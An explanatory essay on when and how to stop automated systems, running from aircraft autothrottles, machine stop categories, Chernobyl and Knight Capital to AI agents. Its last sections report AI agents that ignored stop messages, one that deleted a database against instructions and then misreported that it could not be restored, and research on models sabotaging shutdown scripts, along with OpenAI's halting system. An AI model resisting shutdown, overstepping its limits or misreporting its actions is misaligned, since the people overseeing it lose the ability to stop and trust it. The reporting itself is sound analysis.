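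The crew nearly restored speed control by accident. Each pilot has a flight director, which shows where to point the aircraft. With the autopilot off, having both flight directors off at the same time would have returned the autothrottle to its speed mode, and it would have held 137 knots. Asiana pilots had an informal habit of switching both off on visual approaches, then switching the monitoring pilot's back on, but this crew switched off only one. According to the NTSB's investigation slides, *Operational Factors*, Boeing's 777 crew manuals did not mention the effect on the autothrottle.

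Boeing had a reasonable purpose for HOLD, which let pilots adjust the thrust briefly by moving the levers. On older models, they had to disengage the autothrottle to do this, according to Roger Cox, an NTSB investigator who worked on the accident. Strangely, though, an autothrottle that a pilot had disconnected altogether could switch itself back on when the aircraft became too slow, while one in HOLD, which was still connected, did not. The captain had seen this protection demonstrated in a simulator and told investigators that it had "astonished" him, according to Informa Markets. Neither Asiana's training nor Boeing's manuals mentioned the exception.

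### Air France Flight 072 at Papeete

In San Francisco, the autothrottle yielded to the pilot and did not resume. An Air France crew landing in Tahiti twenty years earlier had the opposite problem.

On the night of 13 September 1993, the first officer of a Boeing 747-400 was flying an approach to Papeete by hand. The autothrottle was holding 149 knots in a mode that followed a vertical path programmed into the flight computer. At about 500 feet, the path reached the missed approach point, where a crew must see the runway or abandon the landing. The system was designed to start a go-around if the crew had not disengaged the mode by then, so it increased thrust for a climb, but the nose did not rise because the autopilot was off.

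The crew did not notice the extra thrust for almost 20 seconds, by which time the aircraft had accelerated to 189 knots and stopped descending. The first officer then pulled the four thrust levers back to idle and held them there against the forward push of the autothrottle, which he had not disconnected. Two seconds before touchdown, the lever for the left outer engine slipped from his hand and moved to full thrust without either pilot noticing.

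The aircraft landed about 3,000 feet down the runway, almost 20 knots too fast. The crew selected reverse thrust on the other three engines. Because one lever was fully forward, the automatic brakes switched off and the spoilers, wing panels that help an aircraft stop, did not rise automatically. The pilots were slow to brake by hand. With one engine pushing forward and three pulling back, the aircraft veered right and ended up in a lagoon. Everyone escaped, with four minor injuries. The pilots shut down three engines, but the fourth did not respond, and firefighters eventually stopped it by spraying water into its intake.

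This accident involved a control conflict, because the first officer was working against the autothrottle by hand. The crew also did not know that the system had begun a go-around or that one lever could disable two of the systems they needed for stopping. The FAA thinks the crew could have landed successfully if they had disconnected the autothrottle. It also notes that they should have abandoned the landing once the approach became unstable.

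Boeing had advised crews to disconnect the autothrottle before the missed approach point, but had not told Air France what would happen if crews left it connected. Boeing later changed the system's logic. French investigators recommended studying whether automation should disconnect when a pilot acts against it, or at least alert the crew to the conflict.

The two Boeing autothrottles responded differently when pilots pulled the levers back. At Papeete, the automatic command stayed in place, so the override ended when the pilot let go. At San Francisco, the pull removed the automatic command, and the effect lasted after the pilot let go. A pilot cannot tell from the movement of the levers which kind of override has occurred. The FAA concluded from Papeete that pilots who override automatic flight controls should immediately disconnect them. That would have been good advice in San Francisco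 too, because a fully disconnected autothrottle could have switched itself back on at low speed, though perhaps not soon enough.

### How often pilots are surprised

Surprises are fairly common, but accidents like these are very rare. De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, analysed questionnaires from 200 airline pilots in the Netherlands, who each experienced about three surprises a year. The median pilot made 28 flights a month, so this is roughly one surprise in every 110 flights. In 90% of cases the surprise did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one case involved damage. De Boer and Hurts's earlier report on the same survey, *Automation surprise*, also concluded that serious consequences were rare.

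These figures depend on what pilots remember and leave out confusion they never discovered. Such a survey would not have picked up the Asiana trainee's belief about the autothrottle before the accident, because nothing had yet contradicted it.

Sarter and Woods had found that surprises were widespread in an earlier generation of aircraft. They sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. About two-thirds agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Twenty-eight described modes that changed without a command from the pilot. Because so few pilots replied, and those who had been surprised may have been more likely to do so, the replies are more useful for showing what kinds of surprises happen than how many pilots have them.

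Pilots often discover an automation surprise from the aircraft's behavior. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, examined 234 surprises that US airline crews reported to a national safety database in 2012. In 64% of them, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. More than half happened during arrival and approach, when crews have less time and height to recover.

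The studies differ on who first notices an automation surprise. In the Dutch survey, 89% of pilots said they had discovered their latest surprise themselves, and none credited air traffic control. In the US reports, controllers noticed before the crew or at the same time in 20% of all cases, and in 69% of cases where the aircraft strayed from its course. The most likely explanation is that crews are more inclined to report an event that a controller has already seen, whereas the Dutch survey asked about any recent surprise, however minor.

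Pilots who notice a disturbance often recover from it without working out the cause. Nikolic and Sarter (2005), in *Beyond Automation Surprises*, had 12 Boeing 747-400 pilots fly a one-hour simulated flight containing events designed to test their knowledge of the automation. Overall, the pilots completed the flight successfully, but they seldom diagnosed the cause of a disturbance, because they lacked time or knowledge. The design of the feedback also delayed detection, which made the disturbances worse.

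Trippe and Mauro found that crews recovered by switching to manual control in 45% of the cases where some automation had been in use, and with the automation's help in the rest. But a pilot who keeps using the automation without knowing what went wrong may be surprised again.

### Is surprise a training problem?

Both accidents seem to suggest that better training would solve the problem. The Asiana trainee misunderstood HOLD, and the FAA says that a better-informed Papeete crew would have disengaged the mode and landed safely. Of the 213 cases in which Trippe and Mauro could identify a trigger, 66% involved a mistake by the pilots. Experience also seems to help. In Sarter and Woods' survey, 67% of pilots with at least 1,200 hours on the aircraft disagreed that there were features they did not understand, compared with 28% of those with fewer hours.

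Pilots' confidence is not good evidence of their knowledge. Sarter and Woods tested 20 pilots in a simulator, 14 of them experienced on the 737-300 and six finishing their training. Just before take-off, they asked each pilot how to abort the take-off at 40 knots. If a pilot pulls the thrust levers back below 64 knots, the 737-300's autothrottle pushes them forward again, so the pilot must also disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 left out that step. Three of them realised this when asked about it directly, and two others suggested holding the levers back "just in case". The first officer at Papeete held the levers back in the same way a month after the report was published.

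The pilots were describing a procedure, not performing it, and some might have reacted correctly when they felt the levers move. But the test found a gap in their knowledge that routine flying would rarely expose, since a pilot who makes 28 flights a month can expect a rejected take-off only about once every five years. One participant told the researchers, "I never knew that I did not know this." Experienced pilots did much better than the trainees on only three tasks in the simulated flight, although with groups this small the comparison could easily have missed real differences.

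Time and money for training are also limited. Woods and Sarter report that training managers complained that manufacturers were building systems that took longer to learn than airlines could spare. Pilots therefore learned a basic set of modes in training and the rest on the job. Air France also found that an airline cannot teach pilots what the manufacturer has not explained.

Surprises may instead occur because pilots trust automation too much and stop checking it. De Boer and Dekker argue against this because, in their survey, pilots named excessive trust or complacency as a cause in only 38 of their 180 latest surprises (about 21%). This is weak evidence, because complacent pilots may not recognise their own complacency. Pilots most often cited a system malfunction (63% of cases). De Boer and Dekker interpret these answers as misunderstandings, since aircraft systems rarely fail, but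 that is probably too sweeping, because Trippe and Mauro attributed 24% of the cases they could classify to the automation or another aircraft system.

Many of the pilots' mistakes also had an outside cause. Of the 140 surprises that Trippe and Mauro traced to pilots, 52% arose while the crew was trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control, and another 20% while dealing with an equipment problem. Trippe and Mauro recommend displays that predict what the aircraft will do and simpler arrival procedures, as well as better training.

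Poor feedback and poor knowledge are hard to separate, because pilots learn from feedback. A pilot who misunderstands a mode can learn how it works during an uneventful flight if the display makes mode changes obvious, but otherwise may go on misunderstanding it for thousands of flights. None of these studies compared better training with better displays, so an airline cannot use them to determine which would prevent more surprises for the same money.

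After the Asiana accident, the airline argued that the autothrottle should have maintained speed even after a pilot had put it into HOLD. US and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem, according to KQED. The NTSB wanted both simpler automation and better training. It also noted that the aircraft's low-speed alert was designed for cruising flight. On this approach, the alert sounded seven seconds before the stall warning. The NTSB suggested that such an alert might need to account for height and engine response time. An earlier alert could have helped even a crew that did not know about HOLD.

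## When stopping a machine is itself dangerous

A machine can remain dangerous after it receives a stop command. A saw blade keeps spinning after its motor loses power, and a stopped car may be standing in a lane of moving traffic. Whether a stop is safe therefore depends on how the machine stops and where it ends up.

### Three kinds of stop

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop a machine. In a category 0 stop, the motors lose power immediately. In a category 1 stop, the motors keep power while they brake the machine under control, then lose it once the machine is still. A category 2 stop also brakes the machine under control, but the motors keep power afterwards to hold their position. The table combines definitions from a manual by the motor manufacturer JVL and from Lenze's *Stop-categories (EN 60204)*.

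| Category | While the machine is stopping | Once it is still | Allowed as an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Motors have no power, so the machine coasts or mechanical brakes act | No power | Yes |
| 1 | Motors brake the machine | No power | Yes |
| 2 | Motors brake the machine | Power on, position held | No |

Although cutting the power takes effect soonest, it isn't always the fastest way to bring a machine to rest. A heavy rotor without a mechanical brake might coast for minutes after the power is cut, when its motor could have stopped it in seconds. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of a machine's working area until it has finished coasting.

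Cutting the power can be the wrong choice even when it is quicker. Suppose a robot arm is drawing a metal part out of a press through a narrow opening. The arm's shoulder and elbow joints have to turn together to move the part in a straight line. According to the *Glossaries* of one robot manual, each joint may brake as fast as it can in a category 0 stop, so the arm may leave its programmed path. If the shoulder stops in 0.1 seconds and the elbow in 0.3, the elbow alone swings the part for 0.2 seconds. At an average of half a metre a second, the part moves ten centimetres off its line and may hit the edge of the opening. A category 1 stop would keep the arm on its path.

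A machine making a controlled stop can still hit a person standing in its path, because it keeps moving while it brakes. In a category 1 stop, ABB's IRC5 robot controller brakes the arm with its motors and cuts the power after about one second, according to the company's *Product manual*. An arm moving at one metre a second that braked evenly over that second would travel another half a metre. Controlled braking also depends on the control system, which may be what has failed. Cutting the power after a fixed time limits this danger, because it happens whether or not the braking has worked.

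JVL explains that the standard therefore lets manufacturers choose between categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop after assessing the machine's risks. The standard rules out category 2, presumably because a motor that still has power could start moving again if its controller failed. Category 2 is better for a routine pause when the arm has to keep holding something up.

### A burning train in a tunnel

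The stop categories describe only the machine, but whether a stop is safe also depends on the machine's surroundings when the order arrives. Passengers on a burning train are usually safer if it stops in open country, where they can get out and move away, than in a tunnel, where smoke collects around them and the nearest exit may be far off.

Because stopping a train can itself be dangerous, drivers of many modern trains can override the passenger emergency brake. Under the European Union's technical rules, pulling the handle at a platform, or as the train leaves one, brakes the train at once, since somebody may be caught in a door. Away from platforms, pulling the handle sets off an alarm in the cab. If the driver doesn't acknowledge the alarm within about ten seconds, the train brakes automatically, but the driver can cancel the braking at any time.

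Suppose a 200-metre train is travelling at 40 metres a second (144 kilometres an hour), and a passenger pulls the emergency handle when the front of the train is two kilometres from the end of a tunnel. If the brakes came on at once and slowed the train by one metre per second every second, it would stop after 800 metres, with its front 1.2 kilometres from the exit. Walking out from the front of the train at one metre a second would take 20 minutes. If the driver kept going, the whole train would be outside in 55 seconds.

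Driving on works only if the train can still move, and a fire may damage its power supply or brakes. It also has to be the right response to the emergency. Someone who has collapsed will probably get help sooner at the next station than in a tunnel, but if the train has partly derailed, going any further could make things worse. A driver who cancels the brake without finding out why somebody pulled the handle is therefore taking a risk.

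### The shutdown at Chernobyl

The right way to stop a machine can also depend on its internal condition. At the Chernobyl nuclear power plant on 26 April 1986, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button while a reactor was highly unstable. The shutdown system may have increased the reactor's power before it could reduce it.

In a reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons and sustain a chain reaction. Reactivity measures whether that reaction is growing or dying away. When it is above zero, power rises. Operators lower reactivity by inserting control rods, which contain a material that absorbs neutrons.

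The RBMK reactors at Chernobyl used graphite to slow neutrons, which makes them better at splitting uranium, and water to carry away heat. The water also absorbed some neutrons. Steam absorbed fewer, so reactivity could rise when the water boiled. Other effects outweighed this one in normal operation but not on the night of the accident, so a rise in power produced more steam, which raised the power further.

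*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a second weakness in the control rods. Most rods had a length of graphite attached below the absorbing part. When operators raised the absorber out of the core, the graphite took its place and kept water out of the channel, which increased the effect of raising the rod. But the graphite was shorter than the seven-metre core. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water at each end.

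When a fully raised rod began to descend, two things happened at opposite ends of the core:

- At the top, the absorber started to enter and reduce reactivity.
- At the bottom, the graphite pushed out the water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so reactivity there rose.

The rods were also slow, taking 18 seconds to go all the way in because each one had to push through water in a narrow channel. At a steady speed, the graphite would have taken about three seconds to displace the lower 1.25 metres of water.

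Operators had raised almost all of the control rods. If some of these had been left partly inserted, their absorbers could have begun to reduce reactivity straight away. Xenon, a neutron-absorbing by-product of the reaction, had also built up in the middle of the core, so the upper and lower halves were behaving almost like separate reactors, and absorbers entering at the top could do little to slow the reaction in the lower half.

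The operators at Chernobyl were testing the plant's backup electricity supply, using a slowing turbine to power four of the eight main cooling pumps. The reactor was producing about 200 megawatts of heat when the test began. As the turbine slowed, those pumps slowed too, and more of the cooling water turned to steam. According to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, the operator pressed the emergency shutdown button at 01:23:40 on the foreman's instructions. Three seconds later, alarms indicated that power was rising too quickly and had passed 530 megawatts. The operating log for 01:24 records severe shocks and that the control rods had stopped before reaching the bottom.

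It isn't certain that the shutdown caused the runaway. On one view, the slowing pumps and slightly warmer water were enough to start it, and the operator pressed the button too late. The IAEA's advisers concluded that the descending rods were "probably a decisive contributory factor", but added that it didn't really matter whether the rods were the final cause, because such a defect should never have existed. That is a good argument about the rods' design, since an emergency stop should not be able to increase the power, but it does not show that the reactor would have survived if nobody had pressed the button.

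Engineers had discovered the rod problem in 1983 at Ignalina, an RBMK plant in Lithuania. The chief design engineer told the other plants about it and promised changes to the design, but made none. He also recommended limits on fully raising the rods, but the plants never adopted them. Apparently many people believed the dangerous conditions would never occur.

The Chernobyl operators had little chance of working out that their stop button had become unsafe. They broke a plant rule that required them to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, but they thought the rule was for balancing power across the core and did not know how much it mattered for safety. The computer that calculated the rod equivalent was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result. The IAEA also criticised the operators for changing the test procedure on the spot when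 they couldn't reach the planned power.

After the accident, Soviet engineers improved the shutdown system. They told the IAEA's advisers that they had fitted new rods with longer absorbers and no column of water beneath the graphite, and had cut the full insertion time from 18 seconds to 12. They also gave each reactor 24 fast safety rods that could reduce reactivity substantially in less than 2.5 seconds.

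Other changes kept the reactors away from conditions in which a shutdown might fail. Engineers installed up to 90 extra fixed absorbers in a core and used more highly enriched fuel, which reduced the effect of steam on reactivity. These changes reportedly also increased the equivalent number of rods in the core to between 43 and 48, depending on the reactor. Engineers added a display of the current number to the control room, and new instructions prohibited steady operation below 700 megawatts of heat. These precautions are useful even with better rods, because a shutdown that takes 2.5 seconds can still be too slow if the reactor is unstable enough.

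### The Cruise accident in San Francisco

Engineers call the safe state for an automated vehicle a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the vehicle cannot or should not finish its trip. How low that risk can be depends on what the vehicle is still able to do. For example, the robotaxi company Cruise (2024) described its planned responses to faults of different severity in a filing with California's utilities regulator. With a moderate fault, the car could pull over at the side of the road. If it lost part of its main driving system, it would slow gradually while steering out of high-risk places such as intersections. If it lost all of that system, it could only stop quickly in its own lane.

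Choosing between stopping in place and pulling over is harder after a collision, because a car that still works can do either. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian at an intersection in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then tried to pull over with her underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 12 kilometres an hour.

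| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 s | Cruise car begins to brake and steer |
| 0 s | Cruise car hits her at 30 km/h |
| 1.78 s | It stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over |
| 5.8 s | It detects a fault and begins an immediate stop |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good |

These times come from an investigation by Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired and whose report is part of the filing. To avoid hitting her, the car would have had to start braking as soon as she landed in its lane. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But an attentive driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would have investigated before driving on.

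The car's software detected the impact but got its location wrong. Just before the collision, the laser sensors it used to locate objects detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, and the software placed her at the side of the car. It was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision like this one but to pull over after a side collision, which it rated as less severe.

The car's map also contained a mistake. The car had already stopped in the outermost lane, where the pullover was supposed to take it. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the position and drove on. With a correct map, the car might have stayed where it was even though it had misjudged the collision.

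The car made its final stop because one of the rear wheels had turned by a different amount from the others and the software treated this as a fault in the car, not because it had recognised a person. A side camera had a view of the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software only briefly detected her legs under the car and did not track them.

The pullover was an automatic fallback that no human ordered, so the accident is evidence about the choice of a safe state, not about how well people override such cars.

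Cruise had a sensible reason for moving cars out of traffic after a collision. A car that stays in its lane may cause another crash or block an ambulance, as stalled robotaxis did in the San Francisco blackout. Whether the car should pull over depends on how likely it is that someone is underneath. If, for example, dragging a person is 100 times as bad as the average harm from staying in the lane, the car should pull over only when that chance is below one in 100. A car that has hit a pedestrian and lost track of their position has no basis for an estimate that low.

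In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars. It said that after a collision a car could try to pull over when it should have stayed still, if a pedestrian was low on the ground in front of it. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the US road-safety regulator's investigation, reports Cruise's statement that a car with the update would have remained stationary on 2 October. Cruise had ceased operations by the time the investigation closed, so there will be little further evidence of how well the change worked.

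### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The people overseeing such a system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that allows it "to come to a halt in a safe state" (European Commission, *Article 14*). They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. These abilities are required "as appropriate and proportionate", so they can differ between systems.

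A button that only cut the power might not satisfy Article 14, which requires the system to halt in a safe state. The manufacturer of a robot arm, for example, would have to consider whether the arm could hit something before it stopped. But Article 14 does not define a safe state or set a time limit for reaching one. The word "halt" is also awkward for systems that are safer if they keep moving for a while, though the phrase "a similar procedure" probably allows a command that moves a machine somewhere suitable before stopping it.

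Technical standards could settle such details, but they are late. Partly for that reason, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, which had been due to start applying in August 2026. As of December 2026, nobody yet has to comply with Article 14. The amended dates depend on the type of system:

| Type of system | How the requirement applies | From |
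|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants | Article 14 directly | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | Article 14 directly | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | Through requirements that the Commission must add to machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |
| AI in cars, trains and aircraft | Through sector rules, which must take the Act's requirements into account | No single date |

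Article 14 will therefore apply least directly to the machines for which a badly chosen stop is most obviously dangerous. It originally covered factory robots directly, but the 2026 amendments moved machinery out of the group of products it covers that way. The Commission must provide equivalent protection through machinery law, and whether this preserves the requirement for a safe stop will depend on the wording it adopts.

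Older systems may be exempt for longer. If a high-risk system is on the market before the relevant date, its provider has to comply only after significantly changing the design. The manufacturer can keep selling new units of the same model. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

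## Interrupting software in the middle of a task

A computer can stop running a program in a fraction of a second, but the program's effects may continue. The program may have sent orders that other computers will still carry out, or left a change half made. Other copies of it may also be running elsewhere.

Suppose a shop's program is emailing the wrong prices to customers from four servers, at 1,000 emails a second in total. An engineer notices after 30 seconds and stops one server. By then 30,000 emails have gone out, and the other three servers are still sending 750 a second. If the program records who has received the email only after each batch of 500, restarting it may send some customers a second copy.

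### A bank transfer stopped halfway

Suppose a program moves £100 from Ana's account, which holds £500, to Ben's, which holds £200. It debits Ana's account first and then credits Ben's. If somebody stops the program between these steps, Ana has £400, Ben still has £200, and £100 is missing. The final balances depend on what the operator does next.

| Operator's next step | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
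| Nothing | £400 | £200 | £600 |
| Runs the whole transfer again | £300 | £300 | £600 |
| Runs only the credit | £400 | £300 | £700 |
| Returns £100 to Ana | £500 | £200 | £700 |

Either of the last two steps accounts for all the money only if the program stopped between the debit and the credit. If it stopped before the debit, returning £100 to Ana would leave her with £600, which is £100 too much. Whoever stops the program therefore needs to know how far it had got.

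The usual protection is an atomic transaction, a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. The database keeps a log of the changes and marks the group as committed once the log is complete. If the program stops before that mark, the database undoes the debit when it recovers. If the program stops afterwards, the database makes sure both changes take effect.

Interrupting a transfer safely is harder when the accounts are at different banks. In a method called two-phase commit, a coordinating program first asks each bank to promise that it can complete its part and, if both do, tells them to go ahead. If someone stops the coordinator after the banks have promised but before they hear the decision, neither bank can safely complete or cancel the transfer alone. Both may have to keep the money locked until the coordinator recovers.

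Another protection is to make each step idempotent, which means that running it several times has the same effect as running it once. Subtracting £100 isn't idempotent, because a second run subtracts another £100. A bank can fix this by giving each transfer a unique number and ignoring any number it has already processed. An operator who doesn't know whether a transfer went through can then send it again with the same number.

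Some steps take effect before anyone can undo them. The operator then needs a compensating action, a new step that offsets the earlier one. If Ana sends Ben money and his bank rejects it, her bank can refund her. But if her rent payment bounced in the meantime, the refund won't cancel the landlord's late fee. Other actions, such as emailing somebody's medical records to a stranger, have no adequate compensation.

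### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost control of a trading program for about 45 minutes, which ultimately cost it more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, described the incident in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. SMARS contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

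In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to begin on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight SMARS servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

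When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending orders to the exchanges after the customers' orders had been filled. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, roughly 1,500 a second. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it did not own.

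Knight had some warning. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages when they arrived.

When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring tool didn't display the limit and fell behind during heavy trading. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell which source was responsible. Exceeding the limit did not trigger an automatic stop.

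Knight had no procedures for responding to a serious incident, so it relied mainly on its technology team to find the fault while SMARS continued to trade. In one attempt to fix it, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The SEC found that this made the problem worse. Orders were still arriving with the flag set, and without the new code the flag activated Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC's order does not give the time of the removal or the number of bad trades that followed, so it is impossible to tell how much of the loss the removal caused.

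Undoing an update is often a sensible response when trouble starts just after it, but this works only if the older version can safely handle the inputs it will now receive. Knight's staff restored the old software without removing the new flagged orders.

They would have done better to disconnect SMARS first and look for the cause afterwards. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, disconnecting after five minutes would have left Knight with about $740 million in unwanted positions instead of $6.65 billion. Disconnecting would also have interrupted legitimate customer orders, since SMARS handled about 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares, but that harm would probably have been small compared with the $460 million Knight lost. The SEC said that Knight's technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

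Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) said this was its first case under the market access rule, which it adopted in 2010.

### What a trading kill function cancels

The market access rule requires US brokers to have controls designed to block erroneous or duplicate orders and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. The rule mainly concerns automatic checks before an order reaches the market. It does not require an emergency button, though a broker may need one to comply in practice.

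The European Union explicitly requires a kill function. Under Delegated Regulation 2017/589, a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it uses. It must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client was responsible for each order. A companion regulation, 2017/584, requires trading venues to have their own kill function, which they can use if a firm is technically unable to cancel its orders. These functions can stop one firm while everyone else continues to trade, unlike a market-wide halt.

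A kill function cancels orders that are waiting to trade. It does not reverse completed trades, so the firm keeps any shares it has already bought. Even a waiting order may trade before the cancellation reaches the exchange. Knight's orders were trading so quickly that cancelling the ones still waiting would probably have solved only a small part of the problem. SMARS would also have kept sending new orders unless Knight blocked them.

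A kill function can also leave a firm with half of a trade. Suppose a firm buys £10 million of shares and plans to protect itself against a general fall in prices by selling £10 million of stock-market futures, contracts that make money for the seller if the market falls. If somebody activates the kill function between the two trades, the firm has the shares without the protection, and a 2% fall in their price would cost it £200,000.

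The firm's compensating action might be to sell the shares, but a program that tried to sell $3.5 billion of unwanted shares at once would have pushed prices down and increased Knight's loss. Knight's trades had already contributed to price moves of more than 5% in 75 stocks, and of more than 10% in 37 of them. It makes sense to cancel orders immediately and let people decide what to do with the positions.

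### Stopping an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by issuing commands to other software, reading the results and choosing the next step. If a user types "stop" in the chat, the model may not receive the instruction until the current step has finished, and it may not follow it. Ending the agent's program works even if the model does not follow instructions to stop, but it can interrupt the task at any point, including after a transfer has debited one account and before it has credited the other.

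In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, reported on X that an agent had kept deleting her emails after she told it to stop. She had asked the agent, which ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that can operate a person's accounts, to suggest which emails to delete and wait for approval. When it started deleting them instead, she sent several messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer and ended the program. Yue thought the agent had lost her original instruction when it condensed a long conversation to save space. That may explain why it began deleting emails without permission, but not why the later messages failed to stop it.

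An agent can also mislead the person trying to repair the damage. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live database, although he had told it not to make any changes. The agent said the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it. After stopping an agent, a user therefore needs a record of its actions that doesn't depend on its own account.

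In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025), Wu, Miroyan and colleagues cut reasoning models off during maths and programming problems, or gave them new information while they were still reasoning. When models had to answer early, some continued their reasoning inside the answer, while others stopped reasoning and answered wrongly. When new information arrived late, performance fell by up to 60%. A user who redirects a model late in a task may therefore get a worse result than one who restarts it.

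Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research also tested whether models would allow a shutdown. Each model worked through simple maths problems by running commands on a computer. Partway through, it was told that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut the computer down. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. Their later paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), reported sabotage in up to 97% of runs for some combinations of model and instructions.

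It is unclear how much these results reflect a model's willingness to be stopped, because the models also had instructions to finish the problems, which conflicted with the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the experiment in 2025 with instructions that clearly gave the shutdown priority, and the sabotage disappeared. But Schlatter and colleagues found that explicit instructions did not always eliminate it. The models tested were from 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. Still, a stop mechanism is unreliable if the agent can edit it, whatever its reason for doing so.

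Being able to stop an agent matters more as people give it more freedom. Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users were also more likely to let it act without approving each step. They seem to have moved from reviewing actions beforehand to watching and stepping in. This works only if the agent stops when told to and users can repair whatever it leaves half finished.

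### How fast OpenAI can halt a job

OpenAI has built a system called Control Room that can stop models in its own research without the models' cooperation. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, every research job has an identifying number that a monitoring system or a person can mark as stopped. The software then refuses the job's next request for model output.

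The delay comes from a cache, which temporarily stores permissions so that the software doesn't have to check them for every request. OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate. For now, an agent that issues one command a second could issue about 35 more during the delay. Refusing the agent further output might also not stop a command it has already sent, such as one deleting a large set of files.

The 35 seconds is also only the last part of the override latency, because it starts after the decision to intervene. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports OpenAI's account of an incident in September 2026, in which about two and a half hours passed between an alert and a manual stop. A faster switch would not shorten the time people take to decide. Control Room's monitoring can pause a job without waiting for a person, but every false alarm then interrupts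 useful work.

If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again, so nobody can escape a stop by disabling the switch. This is a sensible choice for research, where an unnecessary stop mostly wastes time and money. In a service that hospitals or banks depended on, the same design would mean that a fault in the switch caused an outage. OpenAI uses Control Room for research and says it has separate ways to shut down its public services.

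### Should the law require an AI kill switch?

On 23 July 2026, US representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

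The bill would apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and a company that defied an emergency order could have to pay up to $20 million a day, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. The government could act after an AI escaped control or did something unintended that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. The bill was still in committee in mid-September.

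Lieu argues, in remarks quoted by CFO Dive, that AI used to only answer questions but now takes actions, such as carrying out financial transactions. An agent can do harm before anybody reads its output, while a wrong answer is harmful only if somebody acts on it. A company should also prepare a way to stop its software in advance, because Knight's staff had to improvise one while the company was losing millions of dollars a minute.

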